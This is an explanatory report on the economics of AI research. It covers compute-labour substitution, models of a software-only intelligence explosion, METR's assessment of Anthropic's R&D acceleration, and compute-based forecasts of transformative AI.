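F is the amount of research a laboratory gets done in a year, K is its experiment compute, L is its research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

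Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of compute and one of labour, equally weighted, and produces one unit of research a year. It then gets more labour but no more compute:

| Labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.8 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.69 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.33 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 8.31 | 31.6 | 266 |
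| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, ten times the labour raises output by 82 per cent when compute is fixed. Hiring still more researchers adds little, because they already have more ideas than they can test, and output never quite doubles. If the elasticity is 2, the same tenfold increase raises output more than fourfold, and further labour keeps adding to it.

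The column for 0.8 shows that the size of the elasticity matters, not just whether it is above or below one. Output still has a ceiling at 0.8, but the ceiling is 16, and a laboratory could speed up its research eightfold before reaching the limit set by its compute. The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute, so doubling a laboratory's chips doubles the maximum output it can reach by adding labour.

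People can hold up research in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers research in which AI can do only a share α of the tasks and the tasks are complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* proves that even with unlimited compute for running AI, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is now human labour alone and σ is the elasticity between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI that can do half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, and AI that can do nine tenths of them raises it at most a hundredfold. Most of the potential gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

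### When research speeds itself up

The elasticity matters most in arguments about whether AI could improve itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a software-only intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this could happen. They assume an AI that can fully replace a human researcher and write total labour as

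L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, A is the efficiency of algorithms, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the start. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms again.

How fast the algorithms improve depends on two more numbers as well as on F. One, φ, describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. If φ is below one, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. The other, λ, allows for waste when many researchers work at once, and it is at most one. Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for explosive growth in each case. In the last column, φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and compute has a weight of 0.5:

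| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so no explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85, so no explosion |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so an explosion |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below one, extra AI researchers soon run out of compute for experiments, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI. But their condition describes the very long run. An elasticity of 0.8 would rule out an explosion unless ideas got easier to find, but it would still allow several years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year.

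A later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), describes two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms can directly help researchers find further improvements. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds up research. The second loop weakens if AI can do only some research tasks, or if laboratories lack compute for running experiments, running AI researchers or training better models.

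The loops sustain an acceleration only if their combined effect is strong enough. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the efficiency researchers add each year by 0.4 per cent through the first loop and 0.7 per cent through the second. The total of 1.1 per cent exceeds the original 1 per cent, so efficiency grows at an ever higher rate. If a shortage of experiment compute cuts the second effect to 0.4 per cent, the total falls to 0.8 per cent, and growth slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips, even though AI is still helping. Predicting whether progress will keep accelerating on its own therefore requires measuring the strength of the loops, not just finding that AI speeds up research.

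### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and compute prices from rental rates for the GPUs each company probably used. They then looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

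The first version of the model treats all compute alike and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second version counts near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest current training run, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

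Both answers can come from the same history. Suppose a laboratory has 10 researchers and runs 10 frontier-scale experiments a year, each using 100 units of compute at $1 a unit. Some years later, compute costs 10 cents a unit, but a frontier-scale experiment uses 100,000 units. The laboratory still runs 10 of these experiments a year, and it now has 30 researchers, paid the same wages as before.

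By the first method, compute has become ten times cheaper and the laboratory uses 333 times as much of it per researcher, which implies an elasticity of about 2.5. By the second method, the price of an experiment has risen a hundredfold, from $100 to $10,000, but the number of experiments per researcher has fallen only from one to a third, which implies an elasticity of about 0.24.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and assumptions:

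| Data or method | All compute treated alike | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but 0.89 is below one, while 2.58 is above it. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true elasticity for that period could also be below one. The evidence that compute and labour are substitutes is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests.

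The second column looks more stable, but the data behind it have a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a press report that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the elasticity would not change, but if it rose or fell over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio implies that every laboratory could always run the same number of frontier-scale experiments, so the quantity the model is supposed to explain never varies.

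Whitfill and Wu argue that if the first version were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs should not change the result, but it does. This test would be more convincing with separate data on research compute. They calculated research compute from training compute, so the two figures share errors, and adjusting for one could change the result even if the first version were right.

Four companies also provide very little independent evidence. Compute prices fell and compute use rose at all of them over the same years, so it is hard to tell whether they used more compute because it got cheaper or because they grew more enthusiastic about scaling. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of these limits and hope to run randomised trials. So far, their study is more useful for understanding the disagreement than for resolving it.

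### How far small experiments can go

Labour replaces compute when clever researchers learn more from each experiment. They can drop bad ideas before testing them, test the rest on small models, and use the results to predict what a large model would do. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version. A laboratory that could reliably extrapolate from tests a thousandth the size of a frontier test could run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one at full size.

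If this advantage stays the same, it only multiplies the number of useful experiments by a constant, so it does not change the elasticity. It would matter much more if AI researchers were better than people at extrapolating from small models to large ones. At an elasticity of 0.5, making each experiment ten times as informative would raise the ceiling in the first table from 2 to 20, with no new chips. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether predictions of large models from small ones can keep improving. The frontier researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed widely about how much could be gained from smaller experiments.

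Some improvements hardly need large experiments. An engineer who rewrites a slow piece of training software can check, without training a frontier model, that it still gives the same results. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut language model training time by 1 per cent. Extra labour should help most with this kind of work.

Past discoveries give some support to both sides. Google spent less than $1,000 on compute for its first transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that even a tiny test would have shown a clear advantage over LSTMs. A small laboratory could therefore have discovered that the transformer was better, but it could not have seen directly how much the advantage would grow with scale. That growth made the transformer worth spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training runs. The $1,000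 figure also excludes compute for any failed designs that Google tried first.

Research on scaling laws shows that small experiments can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size turned out to waste compute when applied to large models. DeepMind corrected it using much smaller models than Gopher, the largest of which had about a seventeenth of Gopher's parameters. But DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher to confirm the prediction, and few companies would risk an expensive product on an untested extrapolation.

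The need to confirm results limits how much compute extra research labour can save. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and then tries the best two at full scale. The small tests together use a tenth of the compute of a full-scale run, so the total is 2.1 runs. Better researchers might be able to pick the right idea from the small tests alone, which would reduce the total to 1.1. Perfect judgment about which ideas to test would then save at most another tenth of a run, as long as the laboratory insists on one full-scale trial. It could save more by confirming ideas at a tenth of full scale, or by testing several in the same run, but it would then be less certain what had worked.

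### Anthropic's acceleration

Better evidence might come from a laboratory whose research labour has grown suddenly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic for this reason and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR worked with the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

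METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

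The estimate depends a good deal on METR's analytical choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

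Including unreleased models also raises the estimated acceleration. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three newer models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders who can test only released models would see less of the acceleration, and they can't check METR's calculation.

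METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI, which Anthropic's researchers use mainly as an assistant. It thinks other causes played a large role at first, in late 2025, but confidently rules out faster growth in training compute. Training compute could still have produced much of Anthropic's progress both before and after October 2025, but if it grew fivefold a year in both periods, it could not explain why progress was faster in the second.

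New methods could also explain a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and already includes the arrival of those models. Reasoning models would explain a second acceleration only if developers had found ways to get more out of them after October 2025. That is possible, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the effect from that of AI assistance.

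### AI labour or research compute?

METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy more research compute to test their extra ideas. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

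Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. If compute rises in step with labour, both need only double, and labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent would attribute 44 per cent to AI labour. He says his conclusion does not depend on this formula.

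His argument shows only what Anthropic had reason to do, not what it did. The company's accounts are consistent with his argument, since research, training and internal use took a larger share of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But that share includes training runs and the cost of running Claude for staff. Experiment compute could explain the acceleration only if it also grew faster than in METR's baseline period, and the accounts don't show whether it did.

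METR and Tadepalli could also both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers so productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. In that sense, AI caused the whole gain. But a government that stopped Anthropic from buying the compute would have prevented much of that gain, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict research compute. AI labour also runs on chips, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of their experiments.

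Researchers cannot infer the elasticity of substitution from the doubling either, because nobody knows how much research labour has grown. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. In a July 2026 note listed among METR's research notes, Thomas Kwa argued that AI had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, based on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day.

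With compute fixed and the same equal weights as in the first table, a 12-fold rise in labour would raise a laboratory's output 1.85-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 2, a 3.3-fold rise in labour would double output. Both results are close to METR's estimate, but another tenfold increase in labour would bring output to only 1.98 times its original level in the first case, compared with 11.5 times in the second.

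METR's interviews and data favour the second laboratory. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence so far against a low ceiling. But METR says it is not confident in this conclusion, and that its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also plans to keep adding compute, so a lack of bottlenecks there would not show that labour could replace compute at a company that had stopped buying it.

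### Redactions and Anthropic's own figures

Readers can't judge the bottleneck evidence for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. METR also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a judgment that nobody can reproduce, made by people who saw more than anyone else outside Anthropic.

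Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The concern about helping other companies go faster is serious if METR is right about the danger of faster progress, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares. Zvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence, which would let someone other than Anthropic decide what has to stay secret.

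METR had already criticised Anthropic's account of its own acceleration in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR said that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. The November findings fit the second criticism, since the researchers METR interviewed still did the work themselves with help from AI.

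In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

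The wording mattered because Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

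The two organisations' numbers are closer than this dispute suggests. METR's estimate of a doubling includes acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic's August statement covered only the part due to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. METR's central guess therefore implies that AI had still not doubled Anthropic's pace in October, though METR's range is wide enough that it may have. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the increase, AI alone has made progress less than 1.5 times as fast.

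## What do forecasts built on compute trends assume?

Forecasts built on compute trends assume that AI reaches a given capability once a developer has enough effective compute, and that recent trends show how soon that will be. The best-known forecasts underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, mainly because algorithms improved faster than predicted. These forecasts also depend on a guess about how much effective compute human-level AI needs, which nobody can check yet.

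### The basic calculation

Most of these forecasts start with how much a developer will spend on its largest training run. Multiplying that by the number of operations a dollar buys gives training compute, and multiplying again by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. The forecast date is the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency > effective compute required

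Epoch AI put the cost of the largest training run in 2023 at $61 million and assumed that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If AI that can do any office job would take 10³⁰ FLOP with 2023 methods, it would need about 41,000 times as much compute as that run. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches that level in just under four years.

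If the task requires a thousand times more compute than the forecast assumes, the predicted date moves back by only two and a half years. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, the same error would delay the date by more than six years. Errors in the estimated requirement therefore shift the date much less when effective compute grows quickly.

Forecasters don't know any of these numbers exactly, so they usually give each one a range, run the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and report how often effective compute passes the requirement by a given year. The ranges don't account for the possibility that the whole approach is wrong. For example, many of the researchers in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling was enough might still accept every trend in the calculation.

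### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, used this method in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that she first estimated how much computation the human brain performs, and then how much computation it would take to train a neural network of similar power.

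The second step was mostly guesswork, so Cotra compared the training with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. One was the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and another was the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. A third used the amount of information in the human genome. For others, she started from the brain's computing power and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. These anchors are many orders of magnitude apart, and Cotra combined them in a weighted average.

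Hadshar, who later tested Cotra's report with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), says Cotra's best guess gave a 46 per cent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's median forecast was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander revisited the report using John Crox's 2025 comparison with Epoch AI's data. The report forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year (coincidentally the same number), while the forecast implied about 2.8-fold. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold forecast. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the forecast's underestimate.

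Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, at 1.3-fold a year or a doubling every 2.6 years, because researchers can't directly optimise for something that nobody has built. The study measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, which had become too easy a target to show how much new methods help at the frontier. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input to her forecast.

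An error in the growth rate compounds. Alexander estimates that the model requires about twelve orders of magnitude of growth. Starting in 2020, that would take 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, until about 2042, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold, until about 2032. Crox did a similar calculation with a later model by Tom Davidson, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, which extends biological anchors to include AI that speeds up research. Davidson's addition had moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Epoch AI's growth rates moved it to 2030.

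Alexander concludes that Cotra got nearly everything right except one input. That is too generous, because the corrected model agrees only with current forecasts, many of which use the same growth rates. The twelve orders of magnitude are still a guess. Alexander is more convincing when he defends the framework against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected a paradigm change to make such calculations useless. No such change had happened by 2026, unless reasoning models count, and they also improve with more compute.

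Another critic, who blogs as Nostalgebraist, complained that a complicated model depended on very few assumptions, chiefly that Moore's law would continue. His more important criticism turned out to be one he mentioned only briefly, that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

### The Direct Approach

In May 2023 Epoch AI published an alternative called the Direct Approach, which bases its forecast on a scaling law instead of the brain. It estimates how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's. Epoch AI reasons that if a model can write a whole scientific paper that nobody can distinguish from a real one, it can probably do much of a scientist's work.

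The part of the loss above the floor, E, measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge. The model in the last row of the scaling-law table at the start of the report was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its loss is 0.138 above E. A perfect judge who starts with no idea and wants to be 90 per cent sure needs evidence worth ln 9, or about 2.2, which takes 16 tokens. People need more, and Epoch AI's median guess is 53 times as many, or about 840 tokens in this case.

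Epoch AI takes a typical scientific paper to be about 5,600 tokens long. For the judge to need that much text, the loss would have to come within 0.021 of the floor, E. Reaching that loss takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the corrected constants, and about 2 × 10³⁰, or some 40 times as much, with the uncorrected constants that Epoch AI used in 2023. Even the corrected formula isn't precise enough for this calculation, because the standard error on E is 0.03, which is larger than the 0.021 gap.

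Epoch AI calls the guess of 53 perhaps the most subjective number in the model. It also gives a wide range for the length of text, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It treats the result as a soft upper limit and scales its estimates down, because an AI might do useful science without imitating scientists perfectly.

Spending has grown and algorithms have improved faster than Epoch AI first assumed. Its early range for growth in spending was 34 to 91 per cent a year. In October 2023 it raised this to between 146 and 246 per cent, and it also raised its range for algorithmic progress slightly. The current estimate, that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year (an increase of about 250 per cent), is at the top of the newer range. After these and some smaller revisions, Epoch AI's model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57 per cent chance of it by 2030. Epoch AI says these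 results show what extrapolation implies and are not its considered opinion.

### Testing the model with other people's inputs

Before Epoch AI's revisions, the Direct Approach had given a median of 2036. Hadshar and FRI wanted to know how much of this depended on Epoch AI's own inputs. From June to October 2022, FRI had run a forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and 89 experts, mostly on AI or on risks to humanity. Some of the questions covered spending on training runs and algorithmic efficiency, so FRI could put the answers into Epoch AI's model:

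| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency each year | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |
| Growth in spending each year | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
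| Group's own probability by 2070 | | 16% | 3.75% |

Growth in spending made the biggest difference to the model's dates, closely followed by algorithmic progress. (The ranges in the first column are 80 per cent intervals and the others run from the median forecaster's 5th percentile to the median 95th, so their widths are not comparable.)

Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with those of the superforecasters lowers the model's probability by 2070 from 76 to 53 per cent. When FRI asked the superforecasters directly, their forecast was another 49 points lower. So about two thirds of their disagreement with Epoch AI would remain even if Epoch AI adopted their views on spending and algorithms. For the experts, about four fifths would remain. A parallel test with Cotra's model also left a large gap, since the superforecasters' inputs gave a probability by 2070 of 35 per cent.

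The test can't show why the gap is so large, so it doesn't establish that the superforecasters rejected the model. FRI kept Epoch AI's figure for the compute required, but a superforecaster might think the true figure is a million times higher and still accept the method. Another might think that no amount of compute would be enough.

The two percentages also refer to different events. The model estimates when someone could train transformative AI, while FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year. A forecaster could expect capable AI by 2045 and still doubt that regulators, factories and customers would move fast enough to produce such growth. Or the superforecasters may have been inconsistent, since it is easy to give an extraordinary event a low probability without working out what one's other answers imply.

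The superforecasters underestimated spending on training runs. Their median forecast for the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Google had already spent almost $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023. If spending grew by 11 per cent a year from $35 million, the largest run would cost about $530 million in 2050. Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5 imply that it cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, so OpenAI may have passed $530 million about 25 years before then.

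The superforecasters' low spending forecasts were sensible at the time. Some teams in the tournament noted that training costs had been stuck around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that Chinchilla had shown that developers were short of data. One predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. Hadshar also points out that some of Epoch AI's research was not yet available when the tournament closed. Because the superforecasters were wrong about spending, the dates the model produced from their inputs are too late by the model's own logic, but they could still be right about economic growth.

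### What a slowdown would do

All of these models need compute to keep growing for years, and none of them can be better than its assumption about what happens otherwise. Suppose compute grows only half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so that it rises by the square root of five, or 2.2-fold, each year. If researchers improve algorithms just as quickly as before, progress in effective compute slows by 30 per cent. If their progress slows in proportion to compute, it falls by half:

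| | Compute each year | Algorithms each year | Effective compute each year | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 5.1 years |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 2.2-fold | 3-fold | 6.7-fold | 7.3 years |
| Both slow | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.9-fold | 10.2 years |

If algorithmic progress doesn't slow, the loss depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a 16-fold annual rate for catch-up, and at that rate the loss would be only 18 per cent. If algorithmic progress does slow, the loss is always half.

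*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues for the second case. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for a 50 per cent chance of success doubled about every seven months.

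In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, λ allows for waste as before, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. Under this formula, if experiment compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiment compute grow together, so if both grow half as fast, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon do too.

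The equation has no term for researchers, so it rules out a software-only intelligence explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. In an appendix they add human staff, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, and find that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They still leave out AI labour. If AI made the effective research workforce grow fivefold a year, the slowdown under their formula would be about a third.

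Whitfill and colleagues also checked how the time horizon changed with training compute within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods to train models of several sizes. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8, with a similar slope in both families, though the relationship levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families are not much evidence, and the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks rather than measuring them.

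The forecast dates are based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as the press reported them in September 2025. Those projections follow the past trend until about 2028 and then slow. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do so 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because developers have to make a larger share of the progress after the slowdown begins. If the levelling off at the top is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

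The assumption of strict proportion has since become harder to defend. It requires the time horizon and compute to have grown at steady rates, but the time horizon began to grow faster around 2024, while Epoch AI's trend for frontier training compute stayed the same. Research compute may have accelerated instead, in which case the proportion could still hold. Otherwise, new methods or AI labour have been contributing to progress in a way that depends less directly on compute, and a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress by less than half.

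### How long compute can keep growing

The most obvious limit is money. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $640 billion a year by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029, around 2 per cent of world output. No company could sustain that without far more revenue than any company has ever had.

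The Direct Approach assumes a limit on how much anyone will spend on a single training run. Epoch AI guesses that this limit is between 0.014 and 1.5 per cent of world output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. If the largest run cost $61 million in 2023 and the cost rises 3.5-fold a year, it will reach the bottom of that range by about 2028 and the top by about 2031.

Chip supply is also a limit. The world's capacity for raw 8-bit operations has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, far more slowly than frontier training compute. If both trends continue after training runs reach their maximum length, a laboratory whose largest run uses a twentieth of the world's capacity would need all of it within five years.

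Adding compute also takes time. A company can rent spare chips within weeks, but a new data centre needs a building and a power supply, and a large enough order of chips needs new factories. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Edelman and Ho that compute growth will slow because these lead times are getting longer. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects the world to hit a compute bottleneck in about 2028, roughly when OpenAI's projections show growth slowing.

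There was little sign of a slowdown in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases would cover more than 22 years of compute at its current rate of spending, so the company is clearly planning to spend at a much higher rate. These figures make a slowdown before 2028 less likely, but if spending keeps quadrupling, the added chips and commitments can't delay one for long.

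### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. It defines this as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

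Until then, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. The METR report changed their minds more than anything else did. They take it to imply that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, and they reach their new dates in several ways:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
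| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste, its ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI adds to their labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
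| Use their existing model, keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The existing model descends from biological anchors. The AI Futures Project explained in August 2026 that, in the model's original version, effective compute determines when AI can take over coding, and the amount required is estimated from METR's time horizons instead of the human brain. Once AI can take over coding, the model lets AI labour speed up research, so compute no longer sets the pace alone. How much compute still matters depends on how well better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Alexander prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because Kokotajlo's require a long argument that compute bottlenecks won't slow algorithmic progress, and Alexander says he can't entirely follow it.

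The first four methods in the table have no separate term for compute. They extend trends from a period in which Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled every year, so they implicitly assume that this growth will continue. That assumption is reasonable for a forecast about 2027, because laboratories have already ordered much of that year's compute, but it would be much worse for 2032.

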